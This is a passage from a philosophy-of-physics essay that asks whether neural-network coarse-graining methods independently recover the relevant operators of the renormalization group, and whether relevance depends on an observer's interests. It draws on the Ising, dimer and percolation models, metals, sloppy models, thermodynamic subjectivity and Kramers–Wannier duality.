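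The experimenter can test other settings in a similar way, by enlarging the block until no new variables appear and widening the buffer until the filters stop changing or the signal disappears into the noise. None of these rules uses the expected answer, so they avoid the circularity of calling a method unreasonable because it gives the wrong variables. But no such rule can determine which micro-variables to record, or establish that the environment should be distant.

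P1 is therefore false as it stands. The algorithm receives samples, information about which sites are near each other, and several settings, only some of which the data can fix. The weaker premise that nobody has to tell the algorithm which function of the recorded variables to look for is defensible, as long as the network can represent that function.

Whether every reasonable method gives the same result depends on what one means by a macro-variable. If it is a particular function of the spins, the methods disagree, since a single spin, a majority vote and a sum weighted toward the edge of the block are three different functions. Even repeated runs with the same settings can produce different functions, as the dimer model's interchangeable filters show. If a macro-variable is instead an operator, the methods come much closer to agreeing. At the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising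 model, the correlations of all three functions fall as the distance to the power −1/4, because each contains the magnetization. Keeping one spin per block loses more information than taking a vote, but both methods measure the magnetization.

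## Other learning objectives and what they find

Most of the learned coarse-grainings so far were trained to keep information about a distant region. Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, that objective can only lead to the leading operator. No such theorem covers programs trained for other purposes, so if they found the same variables, the agreement would resemble Perrin's and support C1 better than another success of RSMI would.

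### An exact mapping

The idea that neural networks perform renormalization is older than RSMI. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, applied it to stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, in which the hidden units of one machine supply the data for the next. They matched such a stack to a method of Kadanoff's called variational RG. Let U(v) be the energy of a spin configuration v, in units of kT. Kadanoff's method gives a coarse configuration h the weight

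Σ exp[T(v,h) − U(v)], summed over v,

where T is an adjustable function. The factor exp T(v,h) stands for the conditional probability of h given v, so for each v it should add up to 1 over all h.

Mehta and Schwab set T = U − W, where W(v,h) is the machine's own energy function. U cancels, and the remaining sum of exp[−W(v,h)] is the weight the machine gives to the hidden configuration h. But the cancellation works for any connection weights, even random ones, so it cannot show that training finds relevant operators. With this T, the factors add up to 1 only if the machine reproduces the magnet's probabilities perfectly. Chung and Kao (2020), in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, conclude that the mapping is not a proper RG step. They add that Kadanoff's method keeps the sum at 1 for all parameter values and uses the parameters to improve an estimate of the free energy. Mehta and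 Schwab themselves note that the two methods approximate in different ways.

Their experiment is more suggestive than the mapping. They trained a stack on samples of a 40×40 Ising lattice slightly above its critical temperature, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Nothing in the network specified which spins were neighbours, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much like Kadanoff's blocks. However, a penalty on the weights favoured units that depend on only a few spins, and neighbouring spins are the most strongly correlated, so any method for finding small groups of correlated spins would probably produce patches. Mehta and Schwab did not calculate exponents for this model, so the patches are the only evidence that the network was renormalizing it.

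### Reproducing the data

A restricted Boltzmann machine normally learns to reproduce its samples. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)],

where P(v) is the true probability of a configuration and Q(v) is the machine's. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits it takes to store a sample using a code designed for Q. A correlation that the machine misses costs the same whether it links neighbours or opposite ends of the system.

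In the toy case from the third section, a distant bit copies a with 10% errors. Suppose we replace b with two fair bits, c and d, which always agree with each other and are independent of everything else. A machine with no hidden units treats all the bits as independent, which wastes 1 bit per sample on c and d and 0.53 bits on a and its copy. A single hidden unit can fully capture only one of these correlations, and capturing the one between c and d saves more bits. RSMI would keep a instead, because c and d carry no information about anything outside the block.

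The decoy spin pairs in the dimer test had the same effect. When the machine trained to reproduce the data had enough units to learn dimer patterns as well, Koch-Janusz and Ringel found that its filters were orthogonal to the RSMI ones. In an ideal filter for the electric field, the weights on parallel edges change sign with every step along a row or a column. In an ideal columnar filter, they change sign in only one of these directions. Multiplying the two patterns edge by edge and adding up the products over an even-sized block gives zero, so the filters are orthogonal. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that machines trained in this way do not generally perform RG, contrary to Mehta and Schwab.

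### A repaired version

Chung and Kao defend the divergence as a training objective, as did the earlier workshop paper *Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). Their method trains a restricted Boltzmann machine on samples and then uses its conditional probability P(h|v) as the coarse-graining rule. This rule adds up to 1 for any weights, so it avoids the flaw in the 2014 mapping. They tested it on Ising models in two and three dimensions and compared it with majority rule. The table gives the exponents y for the temperature and the magnetic field, using the 8×8 filter in two dimensions and the 2×2×2 filter in three:

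| Exponent | Exact or accepted value | Majority rule | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D temperature, one step | 1 | 0.975 ± 0.003 | 1.000 ± 0.002 |
| 2D field, one step | 1.875 | 1.8804 ± 0.0002 | 1.8941 ± 0.0005 |
| 2D field, two steps | 1.875 | 1.8758 ± 0.0003 | 1.8827 ± 0.0003 |
| 3D temperature, four steps | 1.587 | 1.563 ± 0.009 | 1.587 ± 0.003 |
| 3D field, four steps | 2.482 | 2.476 ± 0.001 | 2.4850 ± 0.0008 |

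The learned rule estimates the temperature exponent more accurately than majority rule does, but in two dimensions it is less accurate on the field exponent. It also suppresses long-range couplings more. These results depend on filter size. In two dimensions, 2×2 and 4×4 filters did no better than majority rule on the temperature exponent, while in three dimensions the smallest filter came closest to the accepted value. Without knowing that value, a researcher would need another reason to choose the smallest filter.

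These exponents are also only weak evidence that the rule found the same variable as RSMI. Koch-Janusz and Ringel point out that an exact RG step preserves critical behaviour whatever its weights are. Majority rule gives a two-dimensional temperature exponent of 1.000 ± 0.003 after a second step.

Chung and Kao therefore made a direct comparison by calculating the RSMI of their rule during training on a 4×4 lattice. They report that it rose to its upper limit of ln 2, or one bit. But with a 3×3 filter on a lattice that small, the environment lies right beside the block with no buffer between them, so the test cannot distinguish long-range information from local information.

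They also concede that the criterion for choosing the weights is "entirely arbitrary" from the standpoint of RG. It probably works for the Ising model because neighbouring spins are correlated mainly through their tendency to align, which is also what the magnetization measures at long distances. The samples also contain no decoys, so Chung and Kao's success is compatible with the failure Koch-Janusz and Ringel reported on dimers. The divergence gives the right variable when the strongest correlations happen to belong to the leading operator.

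### Independent variables

Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, instead look for variables that share as little information as possible with one another. Their network is reversible and works on groups of four variables. One kind of layer reduces the dependence between neighbouring groups, and the next layer passes one variable in four to the coarser level and sets the other three aside. Training pushes all the final variables toward independent Gaussian noise.

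This objective is closely connected to RSMI in the ideal case, where the variables set aside at a step are independent of everything else. The variables passed upward then retain all the information that two regions share. Li and Wang's network came fairly close to this ideal on a continuous version of the critical Ising model with 16×16 sites. Its final variables still shared some information with one another, but far less than the original ones did. Each of the four variables at the top responded to a separate region of the lattice, like a wavelet, a function that describes one region at one scale.

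Li and Wang write that their variables may differ from those in conventional RG. Conventional RG repeats a fixed transformation to find a fixed point, while Li and Wang fix the final distribution and search for transformations that lead to it. They trained the network on the energy function, so its success does not support P1 either.

Independence alone cannot determine the variables. If x and y are independent Gaussians with equal variance, then so are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Which pair a network finds depends on its architecture and initialization. In Li and Wang's network, the small blocks and the hierarchy of levels favour variables that belong to a region, so part of the resemblance to block spins comes from the design.

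### Information about the whole configuration

One could also keep as much information as possible about the entire configuration, near and far. Sarra, Aiello and Marquardt (2021), in *Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery*, had to overcome a technical obstacle first. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so a continuous feature y = f(x) carries infinite information about x. They add a little noise to x and subtract the part of the information that diverges as the noise shrinks. (This is the sense of "renormalized" here, and the method involves no RG flow.) For a single feature, what remains is

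entropy of y − average of ln |∇f(x)|,

where ∇f is the gradient of f. Doubling y adds ln 2 to both terms, so the units of the feature make no difference.

In one test, a wave packet of fixed shape sat at a random position in a noisy field, and the learned feature tracked its position. In another, two learned features tracked the elongation and orientation of a liquid drop. These are sensible descriptions, but neither system has a critical point with known scaling dimensions to compare them with. Sarra and colleagues expect the best features to differ between phases of matter, but they did not test this.

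The result also depends on how the noise affects the micro-variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians and x₂ has twice the spread. With equal noise, x₂ scores higher by ln 2, but if x₂ receives three times as much noise as x₁, then x₁ scores higher by ln 1.5. Sarra and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide how to compare fluctuations in quantities with different units, such as positions and momenta. RSMI doesn't require this decision, because relabelling the states of the block or the environment leaves their mutual information unchanged.

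### Predicting the future

Schmitt and colleagues, who compress a system's present state while keeping information about its future, have tried their method on messier data. In a simulation of fluid flowing past a disk, vortices break away at regular intervals. From velocity fields of about 100,000 pixels, the program learned two variables that trace a near-circle, and the spatial pattern they respond to matched the leading mode from a standard analysis. The program also found this periodic motion in a satellite video of clouds streaming past Guadalupe Island, though the video has only 62 frames and covers less than one full cycle.

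Their biological example was a blind test. They received videos of ten colonies of cyanobacteria, in which a fluorescent marker showed the state of each cell's daily clock, but they did not know how the colonies differed. The program took pairs of images three hours apart and compressed them into variables that predict the colony eight hours later. Two variables were enough, and they traced circles when plotted against each other, with a radius that differed from colony to colony. The radius measured how well the cells' clocks were synchronized, and it divided the colonies into two groups. Schmitt and colleagues then learned that the experimenters had given these groups different doses of theophylline, a drug that controlled production of the clock proteins. Unlike in the dimer and Ising tests, the physicists did not know the right variable beforehand, so they could not have steered the program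 toward it.

The program found a slow variable, which need not be a long-distance one. For example, a spin might point up or down at random in each sample, never flip and interact with nothing. Its present state determines its future state, so a time-based bottleneck keeps it, but it carries no information about distant spins, so RSMI discards it. In an ordinary magnet near its critical point, large-scale fluctuations of the magnetization also decay slowly, and the two objectives probably agree. But Schmitt and colleagues compare their variables with slow modes, not with scaling dimensions.

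They also found that the right number of variables depends on the purpose. In a driven wave equation whose state moves around the surface of a torus, two variables captured nearly all the information about the future. Representing the torus without cutting it took three, and writing simple linear equations of motion took four.

Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, compress both the past and the future and maximize the information that the two summaries share. Their program learned two variables from simulated videos of a pendulum, and these correspond smoothly to its angle and angular velocity. They warn that the information needed to reconstruct data may differ from the information that governs the dynamics, as the dimer test also suggests. But a pendulum has only two state variables,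 so the experiment tested whether the program could find them in pixels, not whether it could coarse-grain a system with many parts.

Other recent work combines neural networks with RG without learning which variables to keep. Yasuda and Bischoff (2026), in *A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned Through Path Integrals*, smooth a field by a fixed rule and learn only how the smoothed field evolves. They remark that the purpose of a model, rather than the nature of the system, may determine the scale of interest. Masuki and Ashida (2026), in *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling*, fix the RG flow in advance and train a network to generate images by reversing it. Neither method can provide evidence of convergence, because people chose the coarse-graining.

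### Percolation

In site percolation, each site of a lattice is occupied with probability p, independently of the others, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. On a large square lattice, a cluster crosses from one side to the other when p exceeds about 0.5927. In *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation*, Alvez, Camagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a sample has such a cluster and to mark its largest cluster.

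The network applies the same learned rule at every scale. Each application halves the width of the lattice and describes each new site with 32 numbers, until a single list of 32 numbers represents the whole sample. A larger lattice takes more steps but uses the same rule, so the network has 55,189 parameters at any size. Alvez and colleagues trained it on lattices up to 64 sites wide, and it still worked well when they tested it on lattices up to 1,024 wide. The performance of a standard network without the shared rule dropped sharply on lattices larger than those it was trained on.

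The exponents they fitted to its output were mostly close to the exact values:

| Quantity | Exact value | Fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation length exponent ν | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 1.338 |
| Fractal dimension of the largest cluster | 91/48 ≈ 1.896 | 1.887 |
| Order parameter exponent β | 5/36 ≈ 0.139 | 0.179 ± 0.006 |

The estimate of β is off by nearly seven times its stated error. The internal variables behaved much as RG predicts. As the lattice grew, their average moved toward one fixed point when p was below the threshold and toward another when it was above. Their fluctuations gave a rougher estimate of ν, 1.416.

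However, people chose what this network had to predict. Every training sample was labelled with whether it contained a crossing and with its largest cluster. Since the true crossing probability scales with ν = 4/3, any network that predicts crossings accurately at all sizes will reproduce that exponent. Alvez and colleagues also used the known threshold and ν to decide which values of p to sample. The experiment shows that a shared rule can carry to larger scales the information needed to detect crossings, but the network did not discover that crossings matter.

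RSMI could not have discovered it from the same data. At a fixed p, the sites are independent, so a block shares no information with its environment, whatever the buffer width. A program that looks for long-distance information in the raw occupations therefore cannot detect the sharpest large-scale change in the system. Labelling each site by its cluster would create long-range correlations, but the experimenter would then have chosen micro-variables that already encode connectivity.

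### How far the methods agree

| Objective | What it keeps | Recovers known relevant operators? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a distant region (RSMI) | Long-distance information | Yes, with scaling dimensions for Ising, Potts and dimer models |
| Reproduce the samples (Mehta and Schwab) | The strongest correlations, at any distance | Block-like patches for Ising; the wrong patterns for dimers |
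| Reproduce the samples, with a normalized rule (Chung and Kao) | The strongest correlations, at any distance | Ising exponents in two and three dimensions; no dimer test |
| Make variables independent (Li and Wang) | A reversible description of everything | Wavelet-like variables for Ising; no scaling dimensions |
| Describe the whole configuration (Sarra and colleagues) | What narrows down the configuration most | No test on a critical system |
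| Predict the system's own future (Schmitt and colleagues) | Slow variables | Slow modes, but no comparison with scaling dimensions |
| Predict crossings and clusters (Alvez and colleagues) | Connectivity | Percolation exponents, with a target that people chose |

Most of the agreement concerns the Ising model, which is a poor test of convergence because its magnetization shows up in the correlations of neighbouring spins, in correlations at long distances and in slow fluctuations. Objectives that agree on the Ising model can give different variables on the dimer model, and the two that physicists have compared on it did. This counts against C1 in the robust sense, unless a defender can show that reproducing the data is an unreasonable method without appealing to the expected answer. A defender could exclude objectives that ignore distance, but that rule already assumes an interest in large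 scales.

A fairer test would apply all the label-free objectives to the same dimer samples, including the decoy spin pairs, and measure the scaling dimensions of what each one learns, but none of these works does this.

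## Relevance and the interest in long distances

The definition of a relevant operator already assumes an interest in large scales, because it ranks couplings by how they behave at long distances. Shankar (1993), in *Renormalization Group Approach to Interacting Fermions*, describes the modern cutoff as a line separating "the modes we are interested in" from the others. Gordon and colleagues make the same choice in RSMI through the buffer, whose width they formally take to infinity. This conflicts with P3, the claim that nobody's interests determine which operators are relevant.

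An irrelevant coupling can matter more than a relevant one at short distances, even in the Ising model. Suppose a magnet at its critical temperature has a field coupling of one ten-millionth and an irrelevant coupling of 0.1 with y = −1. Each doubling of the scale multiplies the field coupling by about 3.7 and halves the irrelevant coupling, so the two become equal after about seven doublings, or about 120 lattice spacings. Someone who studies clusters ten spins wide has good reason to ignore the field and keep the irrelevant coupling. The growth rates and the scale where the couplings cross are properties of the magnet, but the investigator chooses which side of that scale to study.

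### Irrelevant operators that matter

Beta decay came up earlier as an effect of an irrelevant operator, and the numbers show how irrelevant it is. At low energies the weak force acts through a product of four fermion fields, each with scaling dimension 3/2. The operator therefore has dimension 6, the same as the φ⁶ term, and its strength also falls as the square of the energy. At 1 MeV, a typical energy for nuclear decay, the suppression relative to the mass of the W boson (80 GeV) is about

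(1 MeV / 80 GeV)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Decay rates depend on the square of this number. The RG correctly predicts that weak processes are slow, but they are still important. A free neutron decays after about 15 minutes on average. The Sun's main chain of fusion reactions starts when the weak force turns one of two colliding protons into a neutron, and the Sun has lasted for billions of years because this step is slow.

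An irrelevant coupling can also be the best clue to what happens at short distances. The coupling in Fermi's theory has units of one over energy squared, and its measured value corresponds to an energy of about 290 GeV. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) recounts that physicists predicted long in advance that the theory would start to fail around 100 GeV. A physicist looking for new particles would learn more from this coupling than from many relevant ones.

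Some irrelevant couplings, called dangerously irrelevant, matter even to people who care only about large scales. One example occurs in a magnet slightly below its critical temperature, by an amount t, with energy per site −atm² + um⁴, where m is the magnetization and a and u are positive constants. The energy is lowest at m² = at/2u. In five dimensions u is irrelevant, with y = −1, but setting it to zero would make the magnetization infinite. A scaling argument that ignores u gives a magnetization proportional to t^(3/4), but the correct power is 1/2.

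Such cases also occur in three dimensions. In a magnet whose spins can rotate in a plane, a weak crystal anisotropy that favors six directions is irrelevant at the critical point, but below the critical temperature it determines which way the magnetization points. So a list of relevant operators can omit something that affects large-scale behavior, even though the list was designed to identify what does. This is a problem for the step from P3 to C1, because the system may fix which operators are relevant without fixing everything that a large-scale description needs.

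### Metals

In some systems, large scales are the wrong ones to study. The electrons in a metal fill the available states up to a momentum k_F, and the boundary between filled and empty states is the Fermi surface. An electron far below it cannot easily change its state, since other electrons already occupy the states nearby. Low-energy processes therefore involve only electrons close to the surface. In copper the surface lies about 7 electronvolts above the lowest states, while the thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.025 electronvolts.

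In most phase-transition problems, an RG step removes short wavelengths and moves toward zero momentum. The review *Fermi liquids and non-Fermi liquids* points out that for electrons in a metal, the cutoff has to be measured from the Fermi surface, |k| = k_F, instead. Shankar keeps the states within a thin shell on either side of this surface and makes the shell thinner with each step. Joseph Polchinski used the same approach in lectures in 1992. In copper, the electrons that remain have wavelengths of about half a nanometre, comparable to the spacing between atoms, so an RG that kept only long wavelengths would remove them.

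With a round Fermi surface in two or three dimensions, this procedure leads to a fixed point that describes an ordinary metal, which Landau had already characterized by an effective mass and a function for the interactions between electrons near the surface. The only relevant perturbations are those that pair electrons and produce superconductivity. In suitable units, the pairing coupling changes as

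V(t) = V₀ / (1 + V₀t),

when the thickness of the shell has fallen by a factor eᵗ. A repulsion of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 by t = 5. An attraction of the same size, V₀ = −0.2, grows without limit as t approaches 5, when the shell is about 150 times thinner, and the metal becomes a superconductor.

The shape of the surface matters too. Shankar finds another relevant flow if large parts of the surface coincide with other parts when shifted by a fixed momentum. This flow leads to a charge density wave, a regular variation in the density of electrons.

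Metals partly support both sides of the argument. There is a reason to narrow the momentum shell around the Fermi surface only because the physicist chose to ask about low energies. But the Fermi surface is a property of the metal, and a physicist who scaled toward zero momentum would keep electrons that hardly take part in low-energy processes. P3 needs rewording, since asking about large scales is only one version of the question. Each example has a direction in which to simplify, and the system determines what remains.

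### Observers with limited resolution

Bény and Osborne (2012) include the observer in their definition of the RG. In *Information geometric approach to the renormalisation group*, they describe it as a family of channels connecting the microscopic world to what someone can observe at a given scale. They develop the idea in *The renormalisation group via statistical inference* (Bény and Osborne, 2014), where Alice has a physical system and Bob sees it only through a noisy channel. Two states that look the same through the channel are equivalent for Bob, so he can use the simpler one.

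In their simplest example, the system is the position x of one particle. Bob's starting hypothesis is a Gaussian distribution with spread τ, and his instrument adds Gaussian noise with spread σ. Bény and Osborne calculate how well Bob can detect small departures from the hypothesis. For the nth in a series of independent departures, the information he receives is a fraction ηⁿ of what a perfect instrument would provide, where

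η = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

If the noise is three times as wide as the distribution, η = 0.1:

| Departure from the hypothesis | Fraction of information that Bob receives | Measurements needed, relative to a perfect instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted mean | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Different spread | 0.01 | 100 times |
| Lopsidedness | 0.001 | 1,000 times |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 0.0001 | 10,000 times |

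Bob can therefore replace an energy function that contains a small x⁴ term with a purely quadratic one, as long as he adjusts the quadratic coefficient to give the same spread. This is a miniature RG step, because the value of a coupling that he keeps now includes the x⁴ term's effect on the spread.

For a field, the information falls off roughly as exp(−k²σ²) at wavenumber k, where σ is now Bob's spatial resolution. Two states are then equivalent if their correlations agree at wavenumbers below 1/σ, the condition particle physicists use when they move a cutoff. If Bob also measures the field's strength imprecisely, he loses information about products of many fields, which is a separate reason to prefer simple energy functions.

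This argument derives the usual ranking from a blurred instrument, but a different instrument would give a different ranking. If Bob's ruler showed only the last digit of each position, he could detect a fine ripple in the distribution but not a large shift of its mean by a whole number of units. Bény and Osborne mention that their method allows experimental limitations unrelated to scale. In their framework, the system and a channel together determine the ranking.

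### Compression for a chosen observable

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2015) starts from a scientist's question rather than an instrument. The scientist specifies an observable to predict, a measure of accuracy and how much each future time matters. The task is then to choose macro-variables, a rule for how they evolve and a rule for predicting the observable from them, so as to best trade off accuracy against the measurement and computation required.

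Their example is a flock of birds. Its detailed state consists of three position coordinates and three velocity components per bird, or 6,000 numbers for a thousand birds. If the observable is the flock's centre of mass, most of these may be unnecessary. Predicting where a single radio-tagged bird will be requires different macro-variables. Both problems have definite answers, so this is a clear case of question-relative objectivity.

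But Wolpert and colleagues also suggest that scientists often become interested in a quantity *because* it makes a good macro-variable. Temperature and pressure, for example, are easy to measure and help to predict many other things. If so, scientists' interests depend partly on the system itself, and the objection to P3 is weaker than it looked, since a variable that helps answer many questions depends less on any one of them.

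### Models with few important parameters

The examples so far have mixed two kinds of simplification that *Invariance before structure* (2026) separates. State-space compression replaces many variables with a few. In parameter-space compression, large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of a model's parameters. Such a model is called "sloppy", meaning that most combinations of its parameters can change enormously without affecting its predictions. The few combinations that do affect the predictions are called "stiff".

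*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) examines where this property comes from. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how easily an observer can tell a model from a slightly altered one. In the first test, particles hop along a line, and seven parameters give the rates of staying put or moving up to three sites either way. An observer who looks after one step can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, the total number of particles and their average drift are easy to measure, the diffusion constant is harder, and finer details of the hopping are much harder. The diffusion equation works for so many substances because it keeps the parameter combinations that remain measurable.

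Machta and colleagues then studied a critical Ising model on a 64×64 lattice with 13 parameters: a magnetic field and 12 couplings between spins at various separations. They coarsened the observations by looking at fewer and fewer of the sites. The information about two combinations of parameters, the field and the distance from the critical temperature, hardly shrank, while the information about the others did. They show that the relevant directions in the RG are exactly those whose information does not shrink under coarsening.

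They emphasize that neither model is sloppy when an observer sees every detail. They add that models in biology also lose their hierarchy if experimenters measure one parameter at a time. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the more general point that without observations, a parameter space has no natural measure of distance, so no direction in it is stiff or sloppy.

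One of their results favours P3, though. The two relevant combinations stand out at the critical point even when the observer sees every spin. The correlations of the magnetization imply that one sample of a 64×64 lattice carries well over a thousand times as much information about a weak field as the same number of independent spins would. The field's importance therefore does not come from poor eyesight. It does depend on the size of the sample, since on a 4×4 lattice the advantage is only about twelvefold. (For temperature the gain is much smaller, because it grows only logarithmically with size.)

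Philosophers disagree about whether stiff parameters support realism. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* discusses a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 15 equations and 48 parameters. A version with 6 equations and 12 parameters works nearly as well for its intended purpose. This smaller version replaces a chain of four reactions and their eight parameters with a direct link that has one parameter. That parameter captures a real regularity, but its meaning depends on the model, because it looks like the rate of a single reaction but actually summarizes several. The paper concludes that stiff parameters support only a minimal realism, similar to what effective realists can claim for quantum fields.

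Sloppiness may not belong to the system itself, since a change of coordinates sometimes removes it. For y between 0 and 1, a polynomial written in powers of y is sloppy because high powers have similar shapes and can substitute for one another. Rewriting it in suitably independent polynomials can remove the sloppiness. Researchers avoid this problem by measuring the whole range of a model's possible predictions, which does not depend on coordinates. But they measure that range in units of the data's uncertainty, so better instruments can make a sloppy direction detectable.

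### Is coarse-graining anthropocentric?

The same dispute is much older in thermodynamics. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads into ever thinner threads until the water looks evenly blue. Entropy increases in a coarse-grained description, which averages over small cells, but stays constant in the exact description, which keeps track of the threads. Critics object that no law of physics sets the size of the cells, so the increase depends on a human choice.

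Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, blames this objection on a bad defence of coarse-graining, that our instruments are too imprecise to see the threads. Imprecision is not sufficient to justify coarse-graining, because variables that match an instrument's resolution may not obey any usable law. Nor is it necessary, since physicists derive the equations of a gas without considering the resolution of any instrument.

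Robertson's alternative criterion is autonomy, by which a coarse-graining is good if the future of the variables it keeps depends only on those variables. The centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge fails this test if the only way to predict it is to track each person and average again. A glider in Conway's Game of Life passes the test. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, and a glider is a small pattern that crosses the grid at a quarter of the maximum speed. As long as nothing is in its way, one can predict its position without mentioning cells, because of the rules of the game rather than the player's eyesight.

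The limits of autonomy also come from the system. In a spin-echo experiment, magnetic spins seem to lose their common direction, then line up again after a radio pulse. This realignment depends on correlations that a coarse description would have discarded, so the coarse description fails.

Autonomy is a better defence of P3 than an appeal to measurement, because it is a fact about the dynamics. But it doesn't select one description. In the Game of Life, the complete list of cells is autonomous, and so is a "summary" that has the same value whatever the cells do. Choosing between cells and gliders requires a preference for brevity or for certain predictions. Robertson accepts that usefulness may depend on human interests, and that a being small enough to handle single molecules might not find the second law of thermodynamics an obvious regularity. The reply is that this is true of all science,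 so it isn't a special defect of coarse-graining. That is a fair defence of thermodynamics, but P3 makes the stronger claim that interests play no part.

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, propose "resource-relative" as a better word for such cases. Suppose a partition separates equal amounts of two very similar gases. Alice has membranes that can tell them apart, and Bob does not. When the partition is removed, Alice assigns the mixture an entropy increase of nR ln 2 and Bob assigns it none, where n is the number of moles and R is the gas constant. For one mole at 300 kelvin, Alice has lost the chance to extract about 1,700 joules of work, which Bob could not have extracted without the membranes.

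Bob can work out exactly what Alice could do with her membranes, so their disagreement is not a matter of opinion. Robertson and Prunkl compare the disagreement to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the frame of reference but everyone agrees on its value in any given frame. They conclude that a relative quantity can be less fundamental without being less objective.

Two recent papers take a similar view. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, find that instruments of limited precision often lead to different conclusions about thermodynamic quantities than a fine-grained analysis does. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that the choice between "objective" and "subjective" is too coarse for thermodynamic concepts.

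The comparison with relativity suits relevant operators well. "The magnetization is relevant" leaves out the direction of scaling, much as "the events were two seconds apart" leaves out the frame. Once someone specifies the direction or the frame, there is nothing left to disagree about. Because relativity does not single out a correct frame, the comparison also implies that a defender of P3 has to give up the idea of a correct direction of scaling.

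### Seeing the world from a distance

A defender could still argue that every agent has to ask about long distances. Any agent occupies a small part of the world, so nearly everything it could learn about or affect is somewhere else. The researcher John Wentworth builds on this idea in his work on natural abstractions. An agent made of many atoms is also far larger than the spacing between them. A person one metre from a magnet is billions of lattice spacings away. On this view, Martians or machines would share the human interest in long distances.

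This makes the question widely shared but not compulsory. An observer far from a system can still learn about its small-scale details, because instruments can amplify them. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one nucleus into an audible click, and in beta decay the irrelevant operator described above causes that click. Living things also depend on very short-range details, such as the fit between an enzyme and the molecule it acts on, so an agent that tracked only what survives averaging over long distances would miss some of what keeps it alive.

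P3 is therefore false in the unconditional sense but holds in the question-relative sense. The evidence supports somewhat more than the question-relative claim, because some questions have shorter answers than others. There is a short answer to what governs the behaviour of a critical magnet at large scales or a metal at low energies, but there may be none to what governs the movements of Cambridge's centre of mass. The system determines which questions have short answers, though people still have to decide which of them to ask.

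## Dual descriptions of one system

Two physicists asking the same question about long distances can start from different micro-variables. Often one of them has left something out, but in some systems both sets of variables are complete and the two descriptions match exactly. Physicists call this a duality. A macro-variable in one description may then correspond to something very different in the other, and a defender of C1 has to explain which of the two the system fixes.

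### What counts as a duality

*Dualities in Physics* (De Haro and Cinti, 2025) defines a duality as an isomorphism between two theories. It pairs the states and quantities of one theory with those of the other, and preserves the values of the quantities and the way states change over time. For lattice models, *Machine learning and optimization-based approaches to duality in statistical physics* (Ferrari, Gupta and Iqbal, 2024) requires that every average in one model equal the average of some function in the other.

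A change of notation also passes these tests. Swapping the names "up" and "down" on every other site of an Ising magnet turns it into an antiferromagnet with coupling −K. Each new spin still corresponds to one old spin, so a block contains the same information as before. The dualities that matter for C1 are those in which a variable at one place has no counterpart at any single place in the other description.

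Duality is much stricter than universality. A magnet and a fluid in the same universality class share critical exponents, but their correlations over short distances differ. Dual models match at every distance, whether or not they are at a critical point.

### The Kramers–Wannier duality

The standard example pairs a hot two-dimensional Ising magnet with a cold one. For the hot magnet, with coupling K, each pair of neighbouring spins contributes a factor

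exp(KSS′) = cosh K (1 + SS′ tanh K),

because SS′ can only be +1 or −1. Multiplying out these factors gives one term for every possible set of bonds. Summing over the spins cancels any term in which some spin appears an odd number of times, so the surviving bonds form closed loops. Each bond in a loop contributes a factor tanh K.

For the cold magnet, with coupling K\*, start with all the spins aligned and flip some regions. The boundaries of these regions are also closed loops, on the lattice formed by the centres of the squares, and each unit of boundary contributes a factor exp(−2K\*). The two sums run over the same loops, so they agree if tanh K = exp(−2K\*), or equivalently

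tanh K\* = exp(−2K).

At K = 0.3 this gives K\* ≈ 0.617. If the model has only one transition, it must occur where K = K\*, which is at K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.441. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located the critical temperature this way in 1941, before Onsager solved the model.

The match extends to correlations. The product of two neighbouring spins in the cold magnet corresponds to exp(−2KTT′) in the hot one, where T and T′ are the hot magnet's spins on either side of the bond. At K = 0.3, this exponential is 0.55 when T and T′ agree, which happens 67.6% of the time, and 1.82 when they differ. Its average is 0.96, the same as the average product of neighbouring spins at K = 0.617. The duality matches only averages, not individual configurations, because the product of two spins is always 1 or −1.

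At the critical point, the average product of neighbouring spins is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 in both descriptions. Heating one magnet slightly from this point corresponds to cooling the other, so the lecture notes *What's Done Cannot Be Undone* (2023) state that the duality reverses the sign of the energy operator.

### Order and disorder

The counterpart of a single spin is the disorder operator, which Leo Kadanoff and Horacio Ceva identified in 1971. Fradkin (2016), in *Disorder Operators and their Descendants*, reviews their construction. To find the correlation between two disorder operators at the centres of two squares, one draws a path between the centres and reverses the coupling on every bond that the path crosses, so that the neighbours on those bonds have lower energy when they differ. The correlation is the total weight of all configurations with the altered couplings divided by the total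 weight with the original couplings.

Moving the middle of the path does not change the ratio, because flipping all the spins between the old path and the new one undoes the move. Fradkin therefore regards disorder operators as local despite their definition. But computing the correlation from spins requires following some path from one end to the other, so a small block of spins does not contain a disorder operator.

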